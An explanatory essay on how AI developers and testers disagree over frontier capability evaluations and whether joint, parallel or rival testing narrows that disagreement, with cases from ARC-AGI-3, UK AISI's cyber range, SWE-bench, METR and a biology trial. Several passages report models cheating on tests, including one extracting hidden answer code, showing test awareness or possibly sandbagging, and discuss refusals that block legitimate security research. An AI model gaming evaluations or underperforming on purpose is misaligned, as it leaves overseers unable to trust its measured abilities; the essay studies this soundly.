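# Shared and competing evaluations of frontier AI capabilities, and whether they narrow disagreement

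## What shared and competing evaluations are, and how to tell whether they worked

A frontier capability evaluation is a structured test of what the most advanced AI models can do. Developers, governments and independent testers run these evaluations largely to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They often disagree about the answer, even after testing the same model. One remedy is to test together, using tools they all accept. Another is to have a rival team challenge the official assessment. Intelligence agencies and arms-control negotiators tried both approaches long before language models existed.

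GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI began to release in September 2026, shows how such a disagreement arises. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation found that people can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same, and the scores differed mainly because of the software connecting them. In ARC Prize's standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other version uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which also keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

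OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, meaning that the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. ARC Prize still prefers the standard version for comparing models from different companies. Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol was tested on the standard version. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison.

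### The parts of a capability evaluation

Testers choose an evaluation's tasks based on what they are worried about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three common designs. A relative assessment compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique, that experts think untrained people lack and would need to cause serious harm. A threat simulation covers a long stretch of the steps leading to harm, for example by giving novices a stand-in for the real task and comparing those who have the model with those who do not. Question sets are quick to run but provide little evidence about real use. Studies with human participants provide better evidence but take far longer.

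Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, Astra scored 17.5% with its reasoning effort set low and 62.7% with it set to the maximum. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester failed to elicit it. It could also mean that the model held back. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records no evidence that they do so spontaneously. The worry has grown since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, Astra's successor, showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. High scores are easier to trust than low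 ones, provided that the answers did not leak into the training data and the model did not cheat.

The harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, manages its memory and records its answers during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra supported the complaint even more strongly. With OpenAI's memory features switched on and reasoning effort set to none, the model still scored 96.7%.

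Harness and elicitation overlap. To compare companies fairly, a tester needs to run every model in the same plain harness, but to estimate the most that a model can do, the tester needs the harness that suits that model best. A tester who wants both results will usually have to run the test twice.

Then someone has to score the output. On UK AISI's simulated networks this is simple, because the model either obtains the target or does not. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves the model needs with the number a typical successful human player needed. For open-ended work such as laboratory protocols, UK AISI uses a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. It grades on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the answer lacks an essential step. The institute checked some of those grades by carrying out the protocols in a laboratory. Without such a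 check, two testers with different judge models could grade the same answer differently and mistake that for a difference in the model being tested.

The last part is the step from a score to a claim about danger, and a score alone is not enough to support that claim. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards apply. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened" targets when given only a general goal.

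Two evaluators got different results when testing whether GPT-6 Astra can break into well-defended systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every completed run, both models took over a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on different targets and found that it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on fully hardened targets.

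These findings may be compatible. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the British test had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion, and that a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. A router error also let the models reach internal systems that the testers had meant to keep out of range at the start. On the other hand, UK AISI thinks that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results. Given the same score, two competent people can disagree about how much the absence of defenders matters.

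### The forms of joint and rival testing

In a shared evaluation, several parties agree on the tests and pool the results. For example, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, jointly assessed the hacking ability of a Chinese company's model. In a parallel evaluation, parties assess the same question separately, without coordinating their methods. For example, UK AISI and Irregular each tested Astra against targets of their own choosing.

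A competing evaluation gives a rival team the job of challenging another group's conclusions, usually from the same evidence. The best-known case is Team B, the panel of outside experts who reassessed Soviet military power for the CIA in 1976. When both teams have the same evidence, they can only disagree about what it means, unlike parallel testers, who can disagree because they looked at different things.

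In a cross-evaluation, each developer runs its own tests on the other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle what evidence would count for each side and then design a study together. The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who disagreed about when people misjudge probabilities, ran experiments this way with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

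"Red team" has different meanings in intelligence work and in AI, and people who move between the fields easily confuse them. In intelligence work, a red team argues against or rechecks a judgment by examining the analysts' reasoning, as Team B did. In AI, a red team attacks a model to find its failures, as UK AISI's specialists do when they write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards. A government that asks for "red-teaming" of a capability estimate could receive either, and a list of successful jailbreaks would not show whether the estimate was sound.

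### Four possible outcomes

Suppose two parties with different estimates go through one of these exercises. Ideally, their estimates move closer together and become more accurate. The parties may also converge on a wrong answer, which is false agreement. Their estimates may stay apart while they identify the question that separates them, in which case the exercise has located the disagreement. Or both parties may become more certain of their original positions. For example, a party that had no say in the tests can dismiss an unwelcome result as the product of a bad test, while its opponent treats the same result as vindication.

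Estimates can converge while becoming less accurate, so an evaluation's effects on disagreement and accuracy need separate checks. The gap between estimates can be measured immediately, but accuracy usually has to be checked later, against what the model turns out to do. In a hypothetical example, one team puts the chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network unaided at 20%, and another puts it at 70%. After a joint exercise, they say 25% and 30%. The gap has shrunk from 50 points to 5. But if the model can in fact do it, the average estimate has moved away from the truth, from 45% to 27.5%, and the exercise has removed the 70% estimate, the one warning a decision maker might have acted on.

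Shared instruments make this kind of failure more likely. If two institutes had run ARC Prize's standard harness on GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, they would probably have obtained similar low scores and might then have agreed that the model was bad at learning from experience. Their agreement would have shown that the measurement was repeatable, but would not have revealed that the harness was erasing much of what the model had worked out. Social pressure can have the same effect, when junior members defer to senior ones or when delegations settle on a midpoint in order to finish.

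Parties make progress when they identify the source of their disagreement, though this can look like failure because the gap remains. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute ended this way, and fairly well. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels and treats them as measures of different things, one of how models compare under the same minimal conditions and the other of how a model performs with its maker's own memory features. A firm that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features can look at the higher score, and an agency comparing several companies' models can look at the lower one, without waiting for agreement on which is the real score.

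Finding the source of a disagreement also helps a decision maker choose which test to fund next. If the argument over Zero Energy is about how much the accidental head start helped, the useful experiment is to remove it. UK AISI intends to do this in the next version, which will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A practical way to tell whether an exercise has found the source of a disagreement or hardened it is to ask each party what result would change its estimate. The exercise has been useful if both can name the same experiment, and probably has not if neither can name any.

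### Who relies on the estimates, and what errors cost

Developers use capability estimates to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Treaty partners use estimates of each other's capabilities to decide whether the other side is complying. Governments use capability estimates to warn the public and to decide whether to intervene. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that after the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The US centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), so outsiders can no longer compare its new findings with anyone else's.

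Underestimating a model's capabilities leaves people exposed. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try, and its fastest run used about $50 of computing. This mistake surfaced in a laboratory, but if a developer had relied on the same forecast to release a model with light safeguards, attackers might have been the first to discover the error. A treaty partner that made the equivalent mistake would stay bound by an agreement that the other side was secretly breaking.

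Overestimates also do harm, though it is less visible. OpenAI makes Astra refuse more kinds of security requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. If the model is less dangerous than OpenAI believes, legitimate researchers affected by that rule lose help with defending networks and nobody gains. A state that overestimates a rival may build weapons against a threat that does not exist, or leave a treaty that was working.

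The amount of evidence a decision maker needs depends on how they weigh these errors. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. That wording puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the probability has to exceed 50%. Two parties who both put the chance at 20% may therefore want opposite decisions, and further tests that leave their estimates at 20% will not settle the matter, because they disagree about how bad each error would be.

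## Finding out what the parties disagree about

When two parties disagree about what a model can do, the dispute may be over the tasks in the test, how testers brought out the model's performance, how they scored it, what the results imply about effects in the world, or the burden of proof at a capability threshold. More testing can settle only some of these disputes, so whoever commissions an exercise should find out what the parties disagree about before choosing its form.

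Each party first writes down a probability for the same specific claim, because "can hack well-defended systems" may mean different things to different agencies. Some disputes end once the wording is fixed. Someone then takes the parties through the five parts and asks, for each part, how far their estimates would move if they had to accept the other side's choice. Suppose one team puts the chance at 20% and the other at 70%. If the first team would move to 55% after accepting the other team's harness, and would barely move for any other part, the harness explains most of the gap, and the next test should compare harnesses. If the teams give the same probability but want different decisions, they disagree about the burden of proof.

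| Part of the dispute | Question for both parties | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Do the tasks work as intended, and do they cover the skills that matter? | Joint expert review of failed and solved tasks; new private tasks |
| Elicitation and harness | Would the model score differently with other tools, memory or effort? | Runs with every combination of the disputed settings |
| Scoring | Would the same runs earn a different score under the other party's rules? | Rescoring the saved runs; new runs after closing loopholes |
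| From test to real effect | Does this score change what people can do outside the test? | Trials with human participants; records of real use |
| Burden of proof | How likely must the danger be before safeguards apply, and who has to show it? | A rule that the parties write in advance |

Rescoring saved runs costs very little and a laboratory trial takes months, so it often makes sense to check the scoring first.

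### Tasks

The coding test SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty tasks can mislead everyone who relies on a score. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in an open-source Python project. The model reads the issue's description and the existing code, then writes a change that must pass tests it cannot see. Three experts checked each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. By early 2026, progress had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the cause was the models' limits or flaws in the problems.

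OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for extra features. In one case, the description covered only one of the three separate bugs that the hidden tests covered.

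OpenAI picked these problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59% fault rate applies only to them and not to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The slowdown in scores was therefore probably caused by flaws in the test rather than a limit on AI coding ability.

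The audit also found errors that raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that included the name of the parameter the hidden tests required. All the models OpenAI probed, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, could reproduce some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so a plausible total is not evidence that the tasks are sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in that benchmark, according to the news site NeuronFeed.

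To settle a dispute about faulty tasks, each party can nominate reviewers. The reviewers examine the failed tasks and a random sample of the solved ones, without knowing which model produced which answer. They include solved tasks because a review of failures alone will miss tests that are too easy to pass. If the parties suspect leaked answers, they need new tasks that nobody has published.

Sound tasks can still cover the wrong skills. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, broadened its test suite in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly but were weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered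 none of the results useful. An evaluator who tests coding and another who tests research judgment could therefore report very different levels of ability without either making a mistake. They can start to resolve the difference by listing the steps that lead to the harm they are worried about. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, prefers tests built around steps that are difficult and necessary for a specific catastrophe.

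### Elicitation and harness

ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, using a different harness for each. The higher score also came from a run with reasoning effort two settings lower. ARC Prize published results for every other combination of harness and reasoning effort, which allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features | Difference in points |
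|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At the same level of effort, the harness changes the score by between 36 and 81 points. Effort changes it by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 points in the other. Astra's score can't be divided into a part due to effort and a part due to the harness, because the effect of each depends on the other. Two parties who vary one setting at a time can easily draw opposite conclusions, so they should run all the combinations. Spending does not explain the gap between the harnesses, since at maximum effort the run with OpenAI's memory features cost $17,332 and the standard run cost $26,098.

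The model matters too, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored below 40% with similar memory features, though on a different set of games. TNW's headline therefore overstates the case by crediting the harness and not the model.

The higher score is the better guide for estimating the danger, because outside developers can use the memory features through OpenAI's Responses API. A serious attacker would probably go further and build custom tools. ARC Prize also tried custom tools, with a harness that let Astra write and run code, and the model built map readers and search programs for individual games. Settings like these can lead to different results even when institutes try to run one test in the same way.

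### Scoring

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A four-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, not that the model runs for four hours.

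To calculate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If a model solves nearly all the short tasks, the estimate of *h* depends on a small number of long ones.

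Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
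|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | METR gave none |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and runs, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The confidence intervals do not capture this spread, because each one describes only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule. The estimate of 270 hours, for example, lies far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours that METR's usual rule gives. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, mainly reflects METR's lack of data on several of the long tasks after it discarded the cheating attempts.

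Each rule has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure treats a model as unable to solve a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with software skills when it may only have found the answer key. Discarding the attempts, which would be reasonable if cheating happened at random, removed some of the most informative tasks here. The usual rule also affects some models more than others. On CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*.

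Two parties can find out how often they disagree about which runs involved cheating by labelling the same saved runs independently and comparing their labels. If they agree on which runs involved cheating but not on how to count them, relabelling will not help. They need to close the loopholes, tell the model plainly which methods are not allowed, and run those tasks again. METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat, so the new runs might involve much less cheating.

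METR did not regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Someone who disputes that conclusion would do better to examine those scores than to argue about whether the right figure is 11 hours or 270.

Time horizons need careful interpretation even when the parties agree about cheating. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Two forecasters who accept all the same data could still disagree about how fast models had improved.

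### From the test to the world

People who accept a model's score can still disagree about what the model can do in practice. Seismologists had a similar problem when they estimated the yield of Soviet nuclear tests from the size of the tremors. Models look less capable at AI research when judged by real work than when judged by benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. On METR's lowest estimate, Sol should already have completed more than half of the tasks in each group. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such figures that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real task that AI can handle.

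He is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap is hard to estimate. The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the average depends heavily on which jobs researchers give them. A better comparison would test models on a fixed sample of real work and have the people who normally do that work judge the results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that top its index of capabilities.

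The same gap appears in biology, where it matters more for safety. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether such ability helps beginners in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters off.

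The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On cell culture alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

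So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36% of the time. A standard calculation suggests that an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this trial had.

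The trial provides good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but very little evidence about the models of 2026. Participants did most of the work with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks or so. Later models may give better advice, and users may have become better at asking for it. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But handling cells and equipment takes practice, and better text may not help much with that. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so claims in either direction are extrapolations.

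Results like these can bring estimates closer together. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction for the AI group was 27%, more than five times the true figure, and the virologists were furthest off. After the respondents learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their estimates moved much closer together. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, so some of the narrowing may have come from following the group.

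### The burden of proof

The developers of two models in the trial had already taken precautions. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with GPT-5 that August, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence of such help. A critic could cite the result of 5.2% against 6.6% to argue that both companies overreacted.

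The trial and the precautions are compatible, because the researchers and the companies were asking different questions. Nobody had shown or ruled out that these models helped beginners complete the whole sequence. The trial's results are still consistent with a doubling of the success rate, and it did not test people with more training or a full attempt to build a weapon. The companies also had to decide months before the results came out, since long studies rarely fit into a product launch schedule. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* similarly advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

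The critic still has a reasonable complaint if a precaution can never end. After a small enough study, a company could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" about almost any model, and the restrictions make work harder for legitimate biologists. A company that makes a precautionary classification should therefore say what evidence would lead it to lift the classification, such as a trial of current models large enough to rule out a doubling of success.

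The rule also has to specify how to treat uncertainty. In a November 2026 investigation, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who judged from the report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the threshold were exactly 2.5 times, companies using this same estimate could act differently. A company that acts on the central estimate would carry on as before, and so would one that waits until the whole range lies above the threshold. A company that acts unless it can rule out having crossed the threshold would have to stop and add safeguards.

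## Choosing between a shared test, parallel tests and a rival team

Once the parties know which part of the assessment they disagree about, they have to decide how closely to work together. If every institute uses the same tasks, software and judge model, their results are easy to compare, but one bad task or weak harness can mislead all of them. If they work separately, they are less likely to repeat one another's mistakes, but their results may be as hard to reconcile as UK AISI's and Irregular's findings on GPT-6 Astra. A rival team that has only the official team's evidence can correct a misreading of that evidence more easily than errors in the data.

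### How shared errors limit the value of pooling

Suppose *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a model can break into a certain kind of network. Each evaluator's errors average zero over many exercises and have the same variance, s². The correlation between any two evaluators' errors is *r*, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error.

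To get the variance of the average estimate, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by n². There are *n* variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², so

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

With four evaluators whose errors are unrelated, the variance of their average is 0.25s². If the correlation *r* between their errors is 0.6, the variance is 0.70s², and the four are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent evaluators. Adding more evaluators with the same correlation barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below 0.6s². Two independent evaluators would bring it down to 0.5s².

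A shared test can still be the better choice if it is much more accurate than any test the parties would build alone. In this example, it would have to cut each evaluator's typical error by about 40% to make their average as accurate as that of four independent evaluators with cruder tests. That would be difficult, though it may be realistic for institutes without their own specialists.

Sharing a test has a clearer advantage when the parties want to compare models. If two evaluators each test a different model, the variance of the difference between their results is 2s²(1 − r). That is 2s² if their errors are unrelated but only 0.8s² if *r* is 0.6, because much of the shared error cancels out. A shared test is therefore well suited to comparing two models' capabilities, while separate tests are better for estimating how capable one model is. But the errors cancel only if they affect both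 models about equally, and a harness can hold back one model much more than another.

Results also shouldn't be averaged when teams are trying to bring out a model's best performance. If three teams fail to get a model through a network's defences and a fourth succeeds without cheating, the model can do it. If each of four teams has a 50% chance of finding a setup that works, and their attempts are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one will find it (1 − 0.5⁴). If they all use the same setup, the chance stays at 50%.

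The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. Evaluators could estimate *r* by testing models whose abilities they already know and checking whether their evaluations tend to contain the same mistakes. Until then, they can at least check for the arrangements most likely to raise *r*.

| What the parties share | Error that can reach all of them | A cheap way to keep some independence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Faulty tests, leaked answers, missing skills | Each party writes some private tasks |
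| Software | A harness that discards useful information or contains a bug | One party builds its own harness |
| Access terms | An early version of the model, active safeguards, too little time or computing | One party negotiates longer or deeper access |
| Judge model | The same wrong answers accepted or good answers rejected | People and a second judge model regrade a sample |

Some errors come from the model rather than the testers. If a model deliberately underperforms whenever it recognises a test, four teams using different harnesses could all underestimate it. They would need a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model does in ordinary use.

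### When many teams analyse the same data

Experiments in other sciences show how far competent teams can differ when they have the same evidence. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. All the teams received the same records, covering 2,053 players and 146,028 player-referee pairs. Each team chose its own statistical method and which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position.

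The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1.31 means the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Results varied about as much among teams with more statistical expertise as among the others, and other analysts' ratings of a team's method did not predict its result.

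The full range makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The two highest estimates were extremely uncertain, and 15 of the 29 teams had estimates between 1.21 and 1.39. The split between the 20 teams that found an effect and the nine that did not also depends partly on the cut-off for significance. One team with an estimate of 1.25 counted as finding an effect, while another with 1.21 did not. Two AI institutes could likewise get results this close and still land on opposite sides of a capability threshold.

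Discussion narrowed the differences between the analysts' beliefs more than the differences between their estimates. Each team received comments on its method from about five others and could revise it before the final analysis. The final estimates still covered the whole range above. The organisers also asked the team leaders four times to rate how likely they thought the effect was, on a five-point scale. The standard deviation of their answers was 0.84 at the start, rose to 1.20 after they finished their analyses, and fell to 0.70 after a group discussion by email. The leaders therefore ended only slightly closer together than they were before seeing any data. Nobody knows the true size of the effect, so the study cannot show whether the discussion made their beliefs more accurate.

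The discussion did identify one source of disagreement. A team leader noticed that some teams may have found no significant effect because they had adjusted for each player's club and league. The data listed only the club and league at the time of collection, but many of the red cards came from earlier in the players' careers. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their analyses without them. A joint review of AI test results could look for sources of disagreement in a similar way, by having each party rerun its analysis with the other's disputed choice.

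A larger study of brain scans found similar variation. Seventy teams received scans of 108 people doing a task about risky decisions and answered nine yes-or-no questions about activity in particular brain regions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues, 2020) reports that no two teams processed the data the same way and that their answers varied considerably. Even teams whose intermediate maps of brain activity closely matched sometimes gave different final answers. When the researchers combined the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. The teams worked independently, so the study does not show whether discussion would have helped, but it suggests that parties should exchange detailed results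 before final answers.

Some of this variation may be avoidable. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) identifies three pitfalls that contributed to it and suggests ways to avoid them. But tighter control does not remove the problem. In the challenge described in *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging*, teams worked with simulated brain scans and had fewer choices than in a real study, but their results still depended on the methods they chose. The evidence on expertise is mixed, since *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* reports that experience did matter for another kind of brain imaging.

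Parallel tests add differences in equipment, staff and samples. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception*, several teams repeated a hearing experiment under a preregistered plan. The teams with the strongest and weakest effects might have drawn opposite conclusions if each had worked alone. The researchers picked out these two teams after seeing the data, which exaggerates the contrast. Even so, an institute whose result differs from a single partner's should not assume that either made a mistake. Repeating each test within each institute would show how much the results vary by chance.

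### When the parties see each other's estimates

Combining independent estimates works because some people guess too high and others too low. If the parties see one another's numbers first, they may lose that benefit. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this with 12 groups of 12 students in Zurich. The students made five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accuracy but not for agreement.

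When students saw other people's answers, they became more confident and their estimates moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so a range built outwards from the middle estimates typically had to include one more estimate at each end to contain it.

This does not mean that the individual students failed to improve. For any set of estimates,

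average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of the estimates

If the variance of the estimates falls and the error of their average stays the same, the individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. Suppose the true answer is 60 and two institutes estimate 30 and 70, which average 50. If both then move to 50, their average squared error falls from 500 to 100, but their combined estimate is still 50 and so no more accurate.

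The distinction helps explain why a later experiment seemed to contradict the Zurich result. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) gave 16 similar questions to American undergraduates, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. People in one condition worked alone. The others first made independent estimates, then spent 90 seconds in an online chat with their group of eight to ten people, then estimated again. After the chat, individuals were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, and the spread of estimates fell on more than 80%. People who worked alone did not improve on any question in their second attempt.

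Gürçay and colleagues measured the accuracy of individuals, while the discouraging result in Zurich was about the group's estimate. The students in the American study could also explain their reasoning, which may have helped those with useful knowledge persuade the rest. AI evaluators have more to gain from such an exchange than students answering the same trivia questions, because one institute may have found a bug or a better prompt that the others missed. But they may also be more reluctant to change their minds, because they have institutional reputations to protect.

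Later work makes it hard to defend a simple rule against communication. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) lists several controlled experiments in which communication made numerical estimates more accurate, including Becker, Brackbill and Centola's *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how the initial estimates are distributed and how far influence is concentrated in a few people. Discussion is therefore riskier when one institute is so prestigious that the others will follow it, especially if that institute is wrong.

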